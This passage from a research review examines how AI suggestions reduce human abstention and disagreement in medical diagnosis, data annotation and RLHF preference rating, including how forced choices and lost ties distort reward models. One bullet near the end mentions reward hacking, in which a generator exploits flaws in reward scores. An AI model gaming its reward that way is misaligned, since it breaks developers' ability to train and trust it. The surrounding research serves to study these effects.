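When pathologists see a few abnormal glands in a prostate biopsy but not enough to diagnose cancer, they can report atypical small acinar proliferation, or ASAP. They can also ask a colleague for a second opinion, which is a form of escalation, or order an extra stain, which postpones the judgment until there is more evidence. *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* reports that pathologists took 17.9 minutes on average to diagnose a case without the stain and 33.4 minutes when they requested it.

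Two studies tested Paige Prostate, software that classifies each slide as benign or suspicious and suggests a grade for any cancer. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies* (2023), Eloy, Marques and colleagues had four pathologists read 105 slides without the software and then, at least two weeks later, with it. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026), Browning, Colling and colleagues introduced the software at three English hospitals and compared 564 cases from before with 604 from after. The table gives percentages of readings in the first study and of cases in the second, without and with AI.

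| | Eloy and colleagues | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 8.1 → 5.5 | 5.9 → 3.9 | 2.9 → 3.2 | 4.8 → 8.1 |
| Extra stain | 46.0 → 36.4 | 38.9 → 24.1 | 25.7 → 14.0 | 40.0 → 20.7 |
| Second opinion | 12.1 → 7.4 | 8.3 → 5.7 | – | – |

The fall in stain requests is the most convincing result, because it appeared in both studies and at every hospital. The fall in second opinions at Hospital A could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and the hospitals show no consistent change in ASAP.

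Fewer requests are an improvement if the AI settled the doubt correctly. In the study by Eloy and colleagues, accuracy was 95.0 percent without AI and 93.8 percent with it, not a significant difference, and reading was about a fifth faster with AI. Pathologists changed their minds about whether a slide showed cancer in only five of 420 readings, and all five changes went from right to wrong. Two of these changes were on the same slide, which both pathologists had called ASAP, matching the final consensus, before switching to cancer with the AI. Five changes are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no sign that the AI was resolving doubts correctly.

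The hospital study is the best evidence about ordinary work, since real patients depended on the reports. Its authors, who include staff of the company that makes the software, describe the missing stains as unnecessary tests. Many probably were, because the mix of diagnoses did not change significantly. However, once the hospitals had fully adopted the AI, the study had no standard for a correct diagnosis except the one the pathologist had made with the AI's help. It therefore could not detect a mistake that the pathologist and the AI both made, even if a stain would have revealed it.

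Browning and colleagues also describe a case from an intermediate phase, in which pathologists recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. One pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious spot, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. The pathologist recorded the spot as benign, knowing that the AI would check the slide next. The AI flagged the spot, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer.

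Here, the AI affected the decision before it had suggested anything, so the effect could not have come from making the pathologist surer about the spot. The pathologist reported a change of threshold, which makes this a rare real example of the second explanation for lower abstention. Relying on a later check was reasonable, and the check worked. But if the AI had missed the spot, nobody would have known that the pathologist had doubts.

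### More confidence among trainees

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians and trainees four written cases each, two of them with AI support. The AI highlighted behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. Participants could refer the child for an evaluation, decline to refer but continue to monitor, or simply decline to refer. The paper reports accuracy and confidence but not how often participants chose the middle option, which would have been a useful measure of equivocation.

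On a scale from 0 to 2, average confidence was 1.33 with AI and 1.09 without it. The p-value for this increase was 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, although the discussion calls the increase significant. The test also treated all 84 decisions as independent, although each person made four of them. Accuracy was 57 percent with AI and 67 percent without it, and this difference was not significant either.

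Nearly all of the increase in confidence came from medical trainees. Their average rose from 0.70 to 1.15, while the average for fully trained clinicians rose only from 1.45 to 1.50. If the pattern is real, trainees are the most likely to stop asking for help, even though they are the people a hospital should most want to keep asking.

### Why doctors might differ from film participants

Expertise seems to make reviewers harder to sway, but it does not clearly keep them using the equivocal category. In Naples, the residents changed more grades than the experts did. Yet with AI, both qualified radiologists in the Malaysian study used the category less, and specialist pathologists in the English hospitals ordered fewer stains.

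Accountability explains even less. In the study by Twilt and colleagues, readers kept using grade 3 even though nobody's treatment depended on their grades. The English pathologists cut back on extra tests even though they were responsible for real patients. The two studies involved different specialties and software, so the comparison doesn't show that accountability is useless, but it does suggest that accountability alone won't keep people expressing doubt.

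Having a named category probably helps reviewers keep giving equivocal answers when they use AI. "PI-RADS 3" is a respectable finding that the next doctor can act on, whereas a participant in the film study who typed "I don't know" had produced nothing useful. But ASAP is also a respectable finding, and it became less common in one of the two pathology studies.

The AI systems in these studies were also far more accurate than the one in the film experiments. Greater accuracy should reduce equivocal verdicts, but it did not do so overall on prostate scans, perhaps because of the form of the advice. A score of 5 out of 10 conveys doubt and can make a reader hesitate over a scan she had thought was clear. Film participants saw a single answer they could copy, and pathologists saw "benign" or "suspicious". No study here directly compared scores with single answers, so this is a hypothesis, but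 it fits the prostate results better than expertise or accountability does.

All of these reviewers worked in medicine, and most were looking for cancer. The results may not apply to content moderators, who may have only seconds for each post, or to lawyers checking documents that software has already sorted. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions may have only two buttons, "allow" and "deny", so any doubts would go unrecorded, as in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues.

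### The right to disregard an AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and stop it. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article explicitly mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

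A person can have the power to disregard an output without having the power to abstain. A recruiter who ignores the software's ranking of a candidate may still have to accept or reject the candidate herself. Article 14 does not require that she have a "cannot judge" option or a colleague to take the cases she can't decide.

The requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, which entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, says they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products.

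## What happens to labels when annotators see AI suggestions first?

Developers use annotators' labels to train and test AI systems, so those labels can affect more people than a doctor's report, which mostly affects one patient. Many annotators now use pre-annotation, in which software proposes a label and a person accepts or corrects it. Experiments show clearly that this moves people's labels towards the software's. It is harder to tell whether people also become less willing to say they are unsure, because the main experiments did not record that separately.

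### Labelling conversations about vaccines

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested pre-annotation with 410 crowdworkers (350 according to the conference abstract), who produced more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the crowdworkers read excerpts from group discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. They ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" for someone whose relatives had influenced a health decision. Five people annotated each of the 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them ticked it.

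A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen. One group saw them as a line of text, another saw the same line with a note that the labels came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted in the form. The researchers then repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with 200 excerpts from discussions about life in Boston.

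The table shows what share of the AI's labels the New York annotators also chose. The first column compares the control group with GPT-4.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions | Llama suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Showing annotators suggestions roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of them supported. The share with unanimous support rose by an even larger factor and was highest when the labels were already highlighted.

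Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the increase may be because the assisted groups had an extra question, in which they rated the suggestions. In the New York experiments, people who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. The annotators in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025) said that AI labels and explanations made a challenging task easy.

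Schroeder and colleagues included test questions to check annotators' attention. Annotators failed 11.6 percent of them, with no significant difference between groups, so the suggestions probably didn't stop people from reading the excerpts. But the researchers had picked questions on which nearly everyone in a trial run agreed (13 or 14 people out of 15 for the New York excerpts), so the results can't show how carefully annotators thought about doubtful excerpts, where a suggestion could most easily change the answer.

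### A better score for the same answers

Developers often grade a model by comparing its labels with people's. A common score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's labels that appear in the answer key, with recall $R$, the share of the key's labels that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a model applies a label to ten excerpts, and unaided annotators also apply it to ten, but only five excerpts are on both lists. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5. Now suppose the annotators see the model's labels first, adopt three more of them and drop three of their own. The two lists now share eight excerpts, and F1 rises to 0.8, although the model's answers have not changed.

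GPT-4's average F1 also rose, from 0.47 against the control group's labels to 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A developer who tested a model against its own labels after people had checked them would get a much higher score than with labels people made without seeing the model's suggestions.

The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about New Yorkers. Without AI, a majority of annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to only four of the 200 excerpts. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, they applied it to 19, which moved it from the least common of three personal motivations to a tie for second. A health department might then conclude that publishing more statistics would persuade people, which would be a mistake unless the unaided annotators had missed this motivation. According to an appendix,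 GPT-4 used this label only 12 times. If the counts are comparable, annotators also added the label to excerpts where GPT-4 had not suggested it, perhaps because seeing it suggested elsewhere led them to use it more freely.

### Did the labels get worse?

A higher F1 doesn't show that the new labels are worse, because GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that hurried crowdworkers had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answer key to check the labels against.

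Much earlier, in 1993, a paper on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences with grammatical labels, compared tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on from scratch with correcting a program's tags. Annotators agreed on 92.8 percent of tags when they worked from scratch and 96.5 percent when they corrected the program's output. The paper concluded that correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate, and many later projects copied the method.

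Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) questioned that conclusion in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. They made three answer keys for 360 sentences. For one key, a person annotated each sentence from scratch and a second person reviewed the result. For each of the other two, people corrected the output of a different parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The table gives the parsers' scores on the strictest measure, the share of words for which a parser got both the grammatical link and its type right.

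| Answer key | First parser | Second parser |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from the first parser | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from the second parser | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Each parser scored highest on the key that people had made from its own output. Each also scored higher on the key made from the other parser's output than on the key people made unaided, because the two parsers shared some tendencies. The same could easily happen with language models. In the New York data, Llama's labels had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's, higher than either model's F1 against the labels of unaided people. An answer key made with one model's help might therefore inflate other models' scores as well.

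Unlike Schroeder and colleagues, Berzak and colleagues also tested quality directly. Where the keys differed, a judge who had not worked on the sentence ranked the options without knowing their source. The judges preferred the human key in about 57 to 64 percent of cases. They preferred it in 74 to 85 percent of cases when a reviewer had approved a choice that only one of the parsers had made, but were split almost evenly when both parsers had made the same choice. The reviewers were students who had trained for two months and practiced for several more, so inexperience doesn't explain why they approved so many mistakes.

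*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that people who corrected a highly accurate parser's output worked faster and more consistently, with no loss of quality. The effect of pre-annotation depends heavily on how often the software is right. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a review of labelling in education research, cites evidence that AI labels can lower people's accuracy when the model is wrong.

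Annotators can also keep leaning towards the software's labels after the suggestions stop. This happened with medical texts in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), but in a second dataset the bias faded. A project that turns off suggestions for its final quality check may therefore not get independent labels.

### Disagreement and doubt

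The New York experiment is good evidence that AI suggestions reduce disagreement among annotators. Of the GPT-4 labels that won a majority, about a fifth received all five votes when annotators saw no suggestions, compared with just under half when they saw highlighted suggestions.

The study by Schroeder and colleagues is much weaker evidence that AI suggestions make annotators less willing to abstain. Annotators had a single box for excerpts that fit no theme and for statements too ambiguous to determine, much like the "Both bad / cannot judge" option described earlier. The paper does not report how often they ticked it. An annotator who was unsure about a single label had no way to record that and could only tick the label or leave it blank, which counted as a "no".

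We might still infer that some abstentions would have disappeared, because annotators often disagree about the same items they abstain on. If a comment is hard to classify, a careful annotator will say she can't tell, and five annotators who have to answer will probably disagree. If all five see the same AI suggestion, they can all accept it, and the labels then show neither abstention nor disagreement.

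Suppose three annotators decide whether each of 100 comments is sarcastic. On 76 comments the answer is obvious. On the other 24 they have no idea, so each guesses, with an even chance of being right. On average, they split on 18 of the 24 and agree by luck on six, and the majority is right on half of the 24, which makes 88 correct labels.

Now the annotators see suggestions from an AI that is right on all the obvious comments and half of the difficult ones, and they copy every suggestion. 88 labels are still correct, but the annotators agree on every comment. The table also includes a version without AI in which annotators may answer "unsure". In each version, an expert corrects the labels on comments where the annotators disagree or answer "unsure".

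| | No AI, must answer | No AI, may say "unsure" | All copy the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with three matching labels | 82 | 76 | 100 |
| Correct labels before the expert's check | 88 | 76 | 88 |
| Comments sent to the expert | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong labels after the check | 3 | 0 | 12 |

Anyone who judged these projects by agreement would pick the one that ended with the most errors. An expert who checked 18 of its labels at random would find only about two of its 12 mistakes. Abstention is a better signal of error than disagreement here because it also flags the comments on which three guesses happened to match.

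In real projects, disagreement and abstention overlap less closely. Annotators can disagree about sarcasm while each feels sure, and then none of them would have abstained. This seriously weakens the New York results as evidence that abstention fell, because the task was subjective and some of the lost disagreement was probably a difference of opinion. Annotators can also share a misconception and so neither disagree nor abstain.

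Copying also weakens majority voting. If three annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time:

$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896$$

If three annotators all copy an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is no better than the AI. Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot in which people made fairly random errors when they worked from scratch and more systematic ones when they corrected software output. They warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when the annotators saw the same suggestions.

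### Doubts with nowhere to go

The obvious test is to give annotators a separate "unsure" button and show AI suggestions to only half of them. Nobody seems to have published such a study in 2025 or 2026.

In an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues that did not include the button, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and had to mark the AI's figure in each as correct or incorrect. People caught 82 percent of the errors in which the figure was garbled and about 77 percent of those in which it came from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. On another table, the AI's figure was correct for a technical reason, and only 21 percent of people accepted it.

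People did worse than chance on both of these. Deference to the AI can't fully explain this, because they wrongly accepted one figure and wrongly rejected the other. They didn't understand the rules well enough to judge, and "I can't tell" would have been the most useful answer. No group worked without AI, so we don't know whether the suggestions made the results worse.

Participants also rejected fewer figures when doing so took more effort. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. This group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Under this rule, a person who suspects a mistake but can't find the right number has a good reason to click "correct". A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors.

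In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians matched phrases in medical notes to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The software could suggest ten concepts for a phrase, and clinicians could search for others. They could also opt out by recording that no concept matched or that the match was ambiguous.

For one group, the researchers secretly removed the right concept from some of the lists. These clinicians got 53 percent of the affected phrases right, compared with 76 percent in the groups that saw full lists or no lists. Some chose a related concept, such as "ultrasonography" instead of "echocardiogram" for "echo". Others recorded that no concept existed, for an average of 6 percent of the affected phrases.

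Those clinicians chose the opt-out "no match" because they trusted the software too much. They seem to have assumed that a concept missing from the list was also missing from the vocabulary. "No match" is a substantive answer, in this case a wrong one, and not an abstention. A researcher who counted every opt-out as an abstention would have concluded that these clinicians were cautious.

Later in the study, the software filled in many annotations in advance, and the clinicians only had to accept, change or delete them. They still corrected wrong labels, but they were slower to reject phrases that the software should not have marked, and they added fewer annotations of their own. Levy and colleagues found that the clinicians thought they had been thorough. The clinicians' failures to add annotations resemble the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

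### When suggestions help

People often don't work carefully even without AI suggestions, which weakens the case against showing them. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used crowdworkers with approval rates of at least 97 percent and tried to stop them from using chatbots. The researchers still rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions, mostly because the workers had not followed the instructions or had obviously not done the task honestly. Disagreement among such workers may only show that some of them were clicking at random, in which case an AI suggestion could remove noise without removing any real doubt.

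Suggestions can also make up for a lack of training. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students sorted tweets about pandemic measures into four categories, with only written guidelines as preparation. Students without suggestions matched the experts' labels on 71 percent of the test tweets, compared with 91 percent for students who saw suggestions from a model trained on the experts' labels. Agreement among the students also rose, from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.78, so here higher agreement reflected more accurate labels.

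However, the model had already seen these test tweets along with the experts' answers, and its suggestions were right on 97 percent of them. When the researchers tested the model on tweets it had not seen, it was right only 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than the students who worked alone. So the experiment shows that very good suggestions help beginners, but it doesn't show that this model would have helped them with new tweets. The students accepted 73 percent of the suggestions in the first round and 72 percent in the second, so they didn't become more trusting.

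Better suggestions would also change the result in the sarcasm example. If the AI were right on 22 of the 24 difficult comments, copying it would give 98 correct labels. Unaided annotators who had to answer would reach 97, even with an expert checking 18 comments. A project with a model that good, and no money for experts, would do better to show the suggestions and accept the loss of disagreement. But it would need some independent labels to find out how good the model is, since labels from people who have seen its suggestions would make it look better than it is.

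Good suggestions can also make careless workers harder to spot. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) reports that one experienced worker submitted most of the low-quality video annotations. The researchers could not tell whether anyone in the two AI-assisted groups put in as little effort, because the AI had already done decent work before people started. They suggest that the AI's work might set a minimum level of quality, but they did not test this. Beck, Lee and colleagues caught one student who accepted almost every suggestion, but only because the student spent less than a second on each tweet. Someone who waited ten seconds before accepting each suggestion would have looked like a careful annotator who agreed with the AI.

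## What does a missing "unsure" do to preference data and reward models?

Preference labels shape a chatbot more directly than most annotations do, and in many of the pairs that raters compare, the two responses are almost equally good. In one pair from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a user wants help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The dataset lists the first as better because it has no label for a tie. But another team trained ten reward models on the dataset, and the average gap between their scores for the two responses was only 0.003. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) argue in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that people would often call such pairs ties.

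If AI assistance makes raters pick a winner when they would otherwise have answered "unsure", the effect depends on how they pick. Random guesses mostly weaken the training signal. But if an AI critique persuades most raters to pick the same side, the reward model learns a strong preference that few of them would have had on their own.

### What raters may answer

Developers give raters very different instructions and, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), often don't explain why. The chipmaker NVIDIA published its guidelines along with a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Raters mark one of the two responses "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or choose "neither response is valid" if both are very bad. There is no option for a tie, and the guidelines tell raters who consider the responses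 tied to "slightly prefer the shorter one".

This rule can make a lack of preference look like a consensus. NVIDIA averages three ratings for each pair, rounds the result to a whole number, and excludes pairs that round to zero from reward model training. Suppose three raters think two responses are tied. If they follow the rule, the pair enters training as a unanimous slight preference for the shorter response. If they each tossed a coin instead, they would disagree three times out of four, and the pair would usually be excluded.

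Raters' willingness to hedge also seems to depend on who manages them. Two companies supplied NVIDIA's raters. One company's raters mostly gave firm verdicts, while the other's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to be decisive, but the second company's raters worked on different prompts, which may have been easier.

Other projects allow ties but restrict them. Under the guidelines in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), raters may choose a tie only when there is "no stable, explainable winner", and should not use one to express uncertainty when one response has a clear advantage. They can flag a faulty item for review, but should still choose an answer if possible. By contrast, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* told annotators they did not have to force a preference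 between equivalent answers.

### What developers do with a tie

Developers can drop ties, split them or model them, and dropping them is common. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's raters for Llama 3 graded the strength of each preference on four levels, and that Meta trained only on the top two. Qwen2's developers avoided close pairs by having a reward model select the best and worst of several responses.

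The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie. It is still in use, for example in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). Under the model, the gap between the scores of two responses, $d = r(A) - r(B)$, is the logarithm of the odds that A beats B:

$$d = \ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)}.$$

A developer who splits ties counts each one as half a vote for A and half a vote for B. To model ties, the developer needs a formula with three outcomes. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), Chen, Yang and colleagues test two older ones. Rao and Kupper's model from 1967 assumes that judges call a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. Davidson's from 1970 can be written as

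$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}.$$

The constant $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues use $\nu = 1$, so two equally good responses tie half the time.

### An example with 100 raters

In an invented example, 100 raters compare responses A and B without assistance, and 50 mark a tie. Another 100 raters first read an AI critique that favours A, and only 5 mark a tie.

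| | Without AI | With AI critique |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 30 | 75 |
| Prefer B | 20 | 20 |
| Tie | 50 | 5 |
| Reward gap, ties dropped | ln(30/20) = 0.41 | ln(75/20) = 1.32 |
| Reward gap, ties split | ln(55/45) = 0.20 | ln(77.5/22.5) = 1.24 |
| Reward gap, Davidson with ν = 1 | 0.40 | 2.47 |

The critique more than triples the gap if the developer drops ties, and multiplies it by six if the developer splits them. Davidson's model with $\nu$ fixed at 1 gives the largest gap because, under that model, a scarcity of ties is further evidence that A is much better. Fitting $\nu$ to these assisted votes lowers the gap to 1.32, but a tie model can't restore ties that raters never marked.

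The lost ties inflate the gap only because they all went to A. If those 45 raters had divided evenly between A and B, the gap would be about 0.2 whether the developer dropped or split the remaining ties.

Forcing people to choose without AI help has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu proved that if raters break ties at random, a Bradley–Terry model underestimates the reward gap between two responses, even with unlimited data. For example, if ties follow the Rao–Kupper model and equally good responses tie half the time, the Bradley–Terry model learns a true gap of 1 as about 0.77. The proof assumes each response is equally likely to win a broken tie, which would not hold if raters had all read the same critique.

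If the critique points out a factual mistake that the unaided raters missed, the larger gap of 1.32 would be the better estimate. The larger gap is a problem when the critique is wrong, or when it favours something that doesn't make the response better, such as a confident tone.

### From a larger gap to a different chatbot

Developers usually train a chatbot to score well while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before this training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result satisfies

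$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\, e^{d/\beta}.$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference labels without a separate reward model, has the same ideal result. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to produce A or B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. With ties dropped, training on the unaided votes would make A 2.25 times as likely as B, and training on the assisted votes would make it 14 times as likely. When the gap is zero, the ratio doesn't change. Ties therefore keep the model closer to its starting point, as Chen and colleagues found.

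Hiring more raters would make the assisted estimate more precise but would not correct it. Its standard error is about 0.25 with 95 decisive votes. If 100 times as many raters all read the same critique, the standard error would fall to 0.025, but the estimate would stay near 1.32.

Collecting more pairs helps if the AI's mistakes follow no pattern, because a critique that wrongly favours a long response in one pair may wrongly favour a short one in the next. If the AI consistently favours long responses, the reward model learns to reward length, and the chatbot will write longer answers even to prompts no rater saw.

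*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of error, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the labels but doesn't make responses better. Earlier theory from Moya and others shows that this reliance can persist even with unlimited data from the same source. Adding ties to the training data can reduce it. To create a tie, software changes an irrelevant feature of a response while keeping its content roughly the same, and training treats the two versions as equally good.

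Some ties help more than others. If the model already gives both versions the same score, training on the tie changes nothing. Under the paper's assumptions, the most helpful ties to add are, on average, those where the model's scores have the largest unjustified gap. Moya and colleagues found that a carefully selected set of ties reduced the reliance about as much as a larger random set.

This suggests that AI assistance could remove the most useful ties first. If the assistant and the chatbot are both biased toward long answers, a tie would correct the chatbot most when two answers differ only in length, but those are also the pairs where the assistant would argue most strongly for the longer answer. This is an inference, because no rater marked the ties in these experiments and no AI advised anyone.

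### Do reward models notice ties and disagreement?

Standard reward models often score one response above the other even when people have no shared preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several ratings per pair. Raters favoured different responses in 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone marked a tie or had only a slight preference. Most of the disagreement came from unclear requests or differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, rather than from mistakes.

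The researchers then trained a Bradley–Terry model on the majority's choices in the first dataset, whose raters could mark ties. When raters agreed on a winner, the model gave the higher-scoring response an average 79 percent chance of winning. When most raters had marked a tie, the average was still 66 percent. Part of the excess over 50 percent could be noise, because the higher-scoring response's chance can't fall below 50 percent. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's lowered the average for ties to 58 percent, but also lowered the average for clear winners to 67 percent.

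Zhang and colleagues also built reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These models picked the preferred response about as well as standard reward models did. They were better at identifying pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, a task on which the standard models did no better than chance. But such models have to learn from recorded disagreement, and AI suggestions reduced disagreement in the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

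Adding ties to training has helped in most experiments, but not all. Liu, Pan and colleagues used a strong reward model to generate labels for training two small models. With only "better" and "worse" as labels, the small models were right 76.7 and 82.4 percent of the time on a separate benchmark. With "same" as a third label, counted as half a win, they were right 80.2 and 85.8 percent of the time.

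In a second experiment, the researchers varied the share of ties in a fixed amount of data. Replacing a quarter to three quarters of the data with ties improved accuracy on data similar to the training set, but results on the separate benchmark were mixed. Training on only ties failed completely, because a model can fit such data by giving every response the same score.

Chen and colleagues tested something close to a forced choice. For translation, they took pairs with almost identical quality scores and labelled the slightly higher-scoring one as the winner. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO training made the translations worse than training on clear winners alone. Labelling the same kind of pairs as ties and using the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model avoided this decline. This supports labelling ties as ties, although software scores, not human doubt, determined which pairs counted as ties.

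Research since then has extended these methods to images and video:

- *SoliReward* (2025) warns that training a video reward model only on wins and losses can encourage reward hacking, in which a generator exploits flaws in the scores. Its authors add ties partly to prevent this.
- *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that Bradley–Terry models often give tied videos sizeable gaps, while a tie model keeps the gaps near zero.
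- *EditReward* (2025) turns some ties between edited images into two opposing labels, because one image may follow the instructions better while the other looks better.

But *RENEW* (2026) found no consistent difference between dropping ties and labeling them 0.5. It used simulated preferences in maze and puzzle tasks, and both versions started from a correct record of which pairs were tied. The result suggests that which method is used may matter little, but it doesn't show that losing the record of ties is harmless.

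Ties can also depend more on the question than on the chatbots. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that 30 to 40 percent of comparisons on chatbot-ranking sites were ties, and that ties were more common on very easy or objective questions. Ignoring ties when updating the rankings improved predictions by 1 to 3 percent. That is a good reason not to treat a tie as proof that two chatbots are equally capable. But a reward model scores individual responses, and two correct answers to an easy question may well deserve the same score.

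### "Equally good" and "I can't tell"

Developers who treat "equally good" and "I can't tell" as the same answer can lose the opinions of the people who were able to judge.

Suppose 100 people compare two pieces of code. Twenty of them can program, and 16 of those prefer A because B has a bug. The other 80 can't tell which is better. If the developer drops the 80, the reward gap is $\ln(16/4) = 1.39$ in favour of A. If the developer splits their votes evenly, the gap shrinks to $\ln(56/44) = 0.24$. If the 80 have to choose and 60 of them pick B because an AI critique praises its tidy layout, B wins 64 to 36 and the gap becomes −0.58.

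Some raters have reportedly lost the option to skip such items. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described new instructions for contractors who rated Gemini, based on reporting by TechCrunch. The contractors could previously skip prompts if they lacked the expertise, such as in coding or mathematics, but were now told, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of expertise.

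Google told Engadget that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. Rating only the format does no harm if the developer uses the rating only for that. Whoever uses the rating can also learn of the rater's doubt from the note, if they read it.

### The missing evidence

No study found so far tests both whether AI assistance leads raters to mark fewer ties or skips and whether that makes the reward model worse. The film experiments measured abstention on open questions, not on comparisons between two responses. The research on reward models tests the effects of adding, removing or relabeling ties, but not why raters might stop marking them.

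A few studies show that choices about raters and rating scales can affect both preference labels and the trained model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues in which the rating scale and the handling of disagreement changed how the trained model behaved. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. It is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that larger models may cope better with noise but still inherit systematic conflicts between raters, so a more capable model may not solve the problem by itself.

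*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers evidence that AI assistance can also improve preference labels. It compared several labelling methods against a trusted set of human labels. On objective questions, people working without language models matched the trusted labels 81 percent of the time, while a combination of language models and people matched 87 percent. On subjective questions, the two methods were almost equal, at 76 and 77 percent. Giving the language models relevant examples of earlier human labels raised agreement to 93 percent on objective questions and 84 percent on subjective ones.

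These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether raters became less willing to mark a tie. They suggest that assistance helps most where someone can check the answer. The difference was small on subjective questions, so there is less reason to show raters an AI opinion on matters of taste, where many genuine ties probably occur.

### Can forced choices recover small differences?

Removing the tie button can help, because people who say "about the same" may still lean slightly one way. Suppose 1,000 unaided raters divide as in the first example, with 300 for A, 200 for B and 500 ties. If the 500 have to choose and split in the same proportion as the others, the total becomes 600 to 400. The gap is 0.41, the same as with the ties dropped, but the standard error falls from 0.09 to 0.06 because twice as many votes count. Even if the 500 choose at random, A wins by about 550 to 450,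 which is unlikely to be luck.

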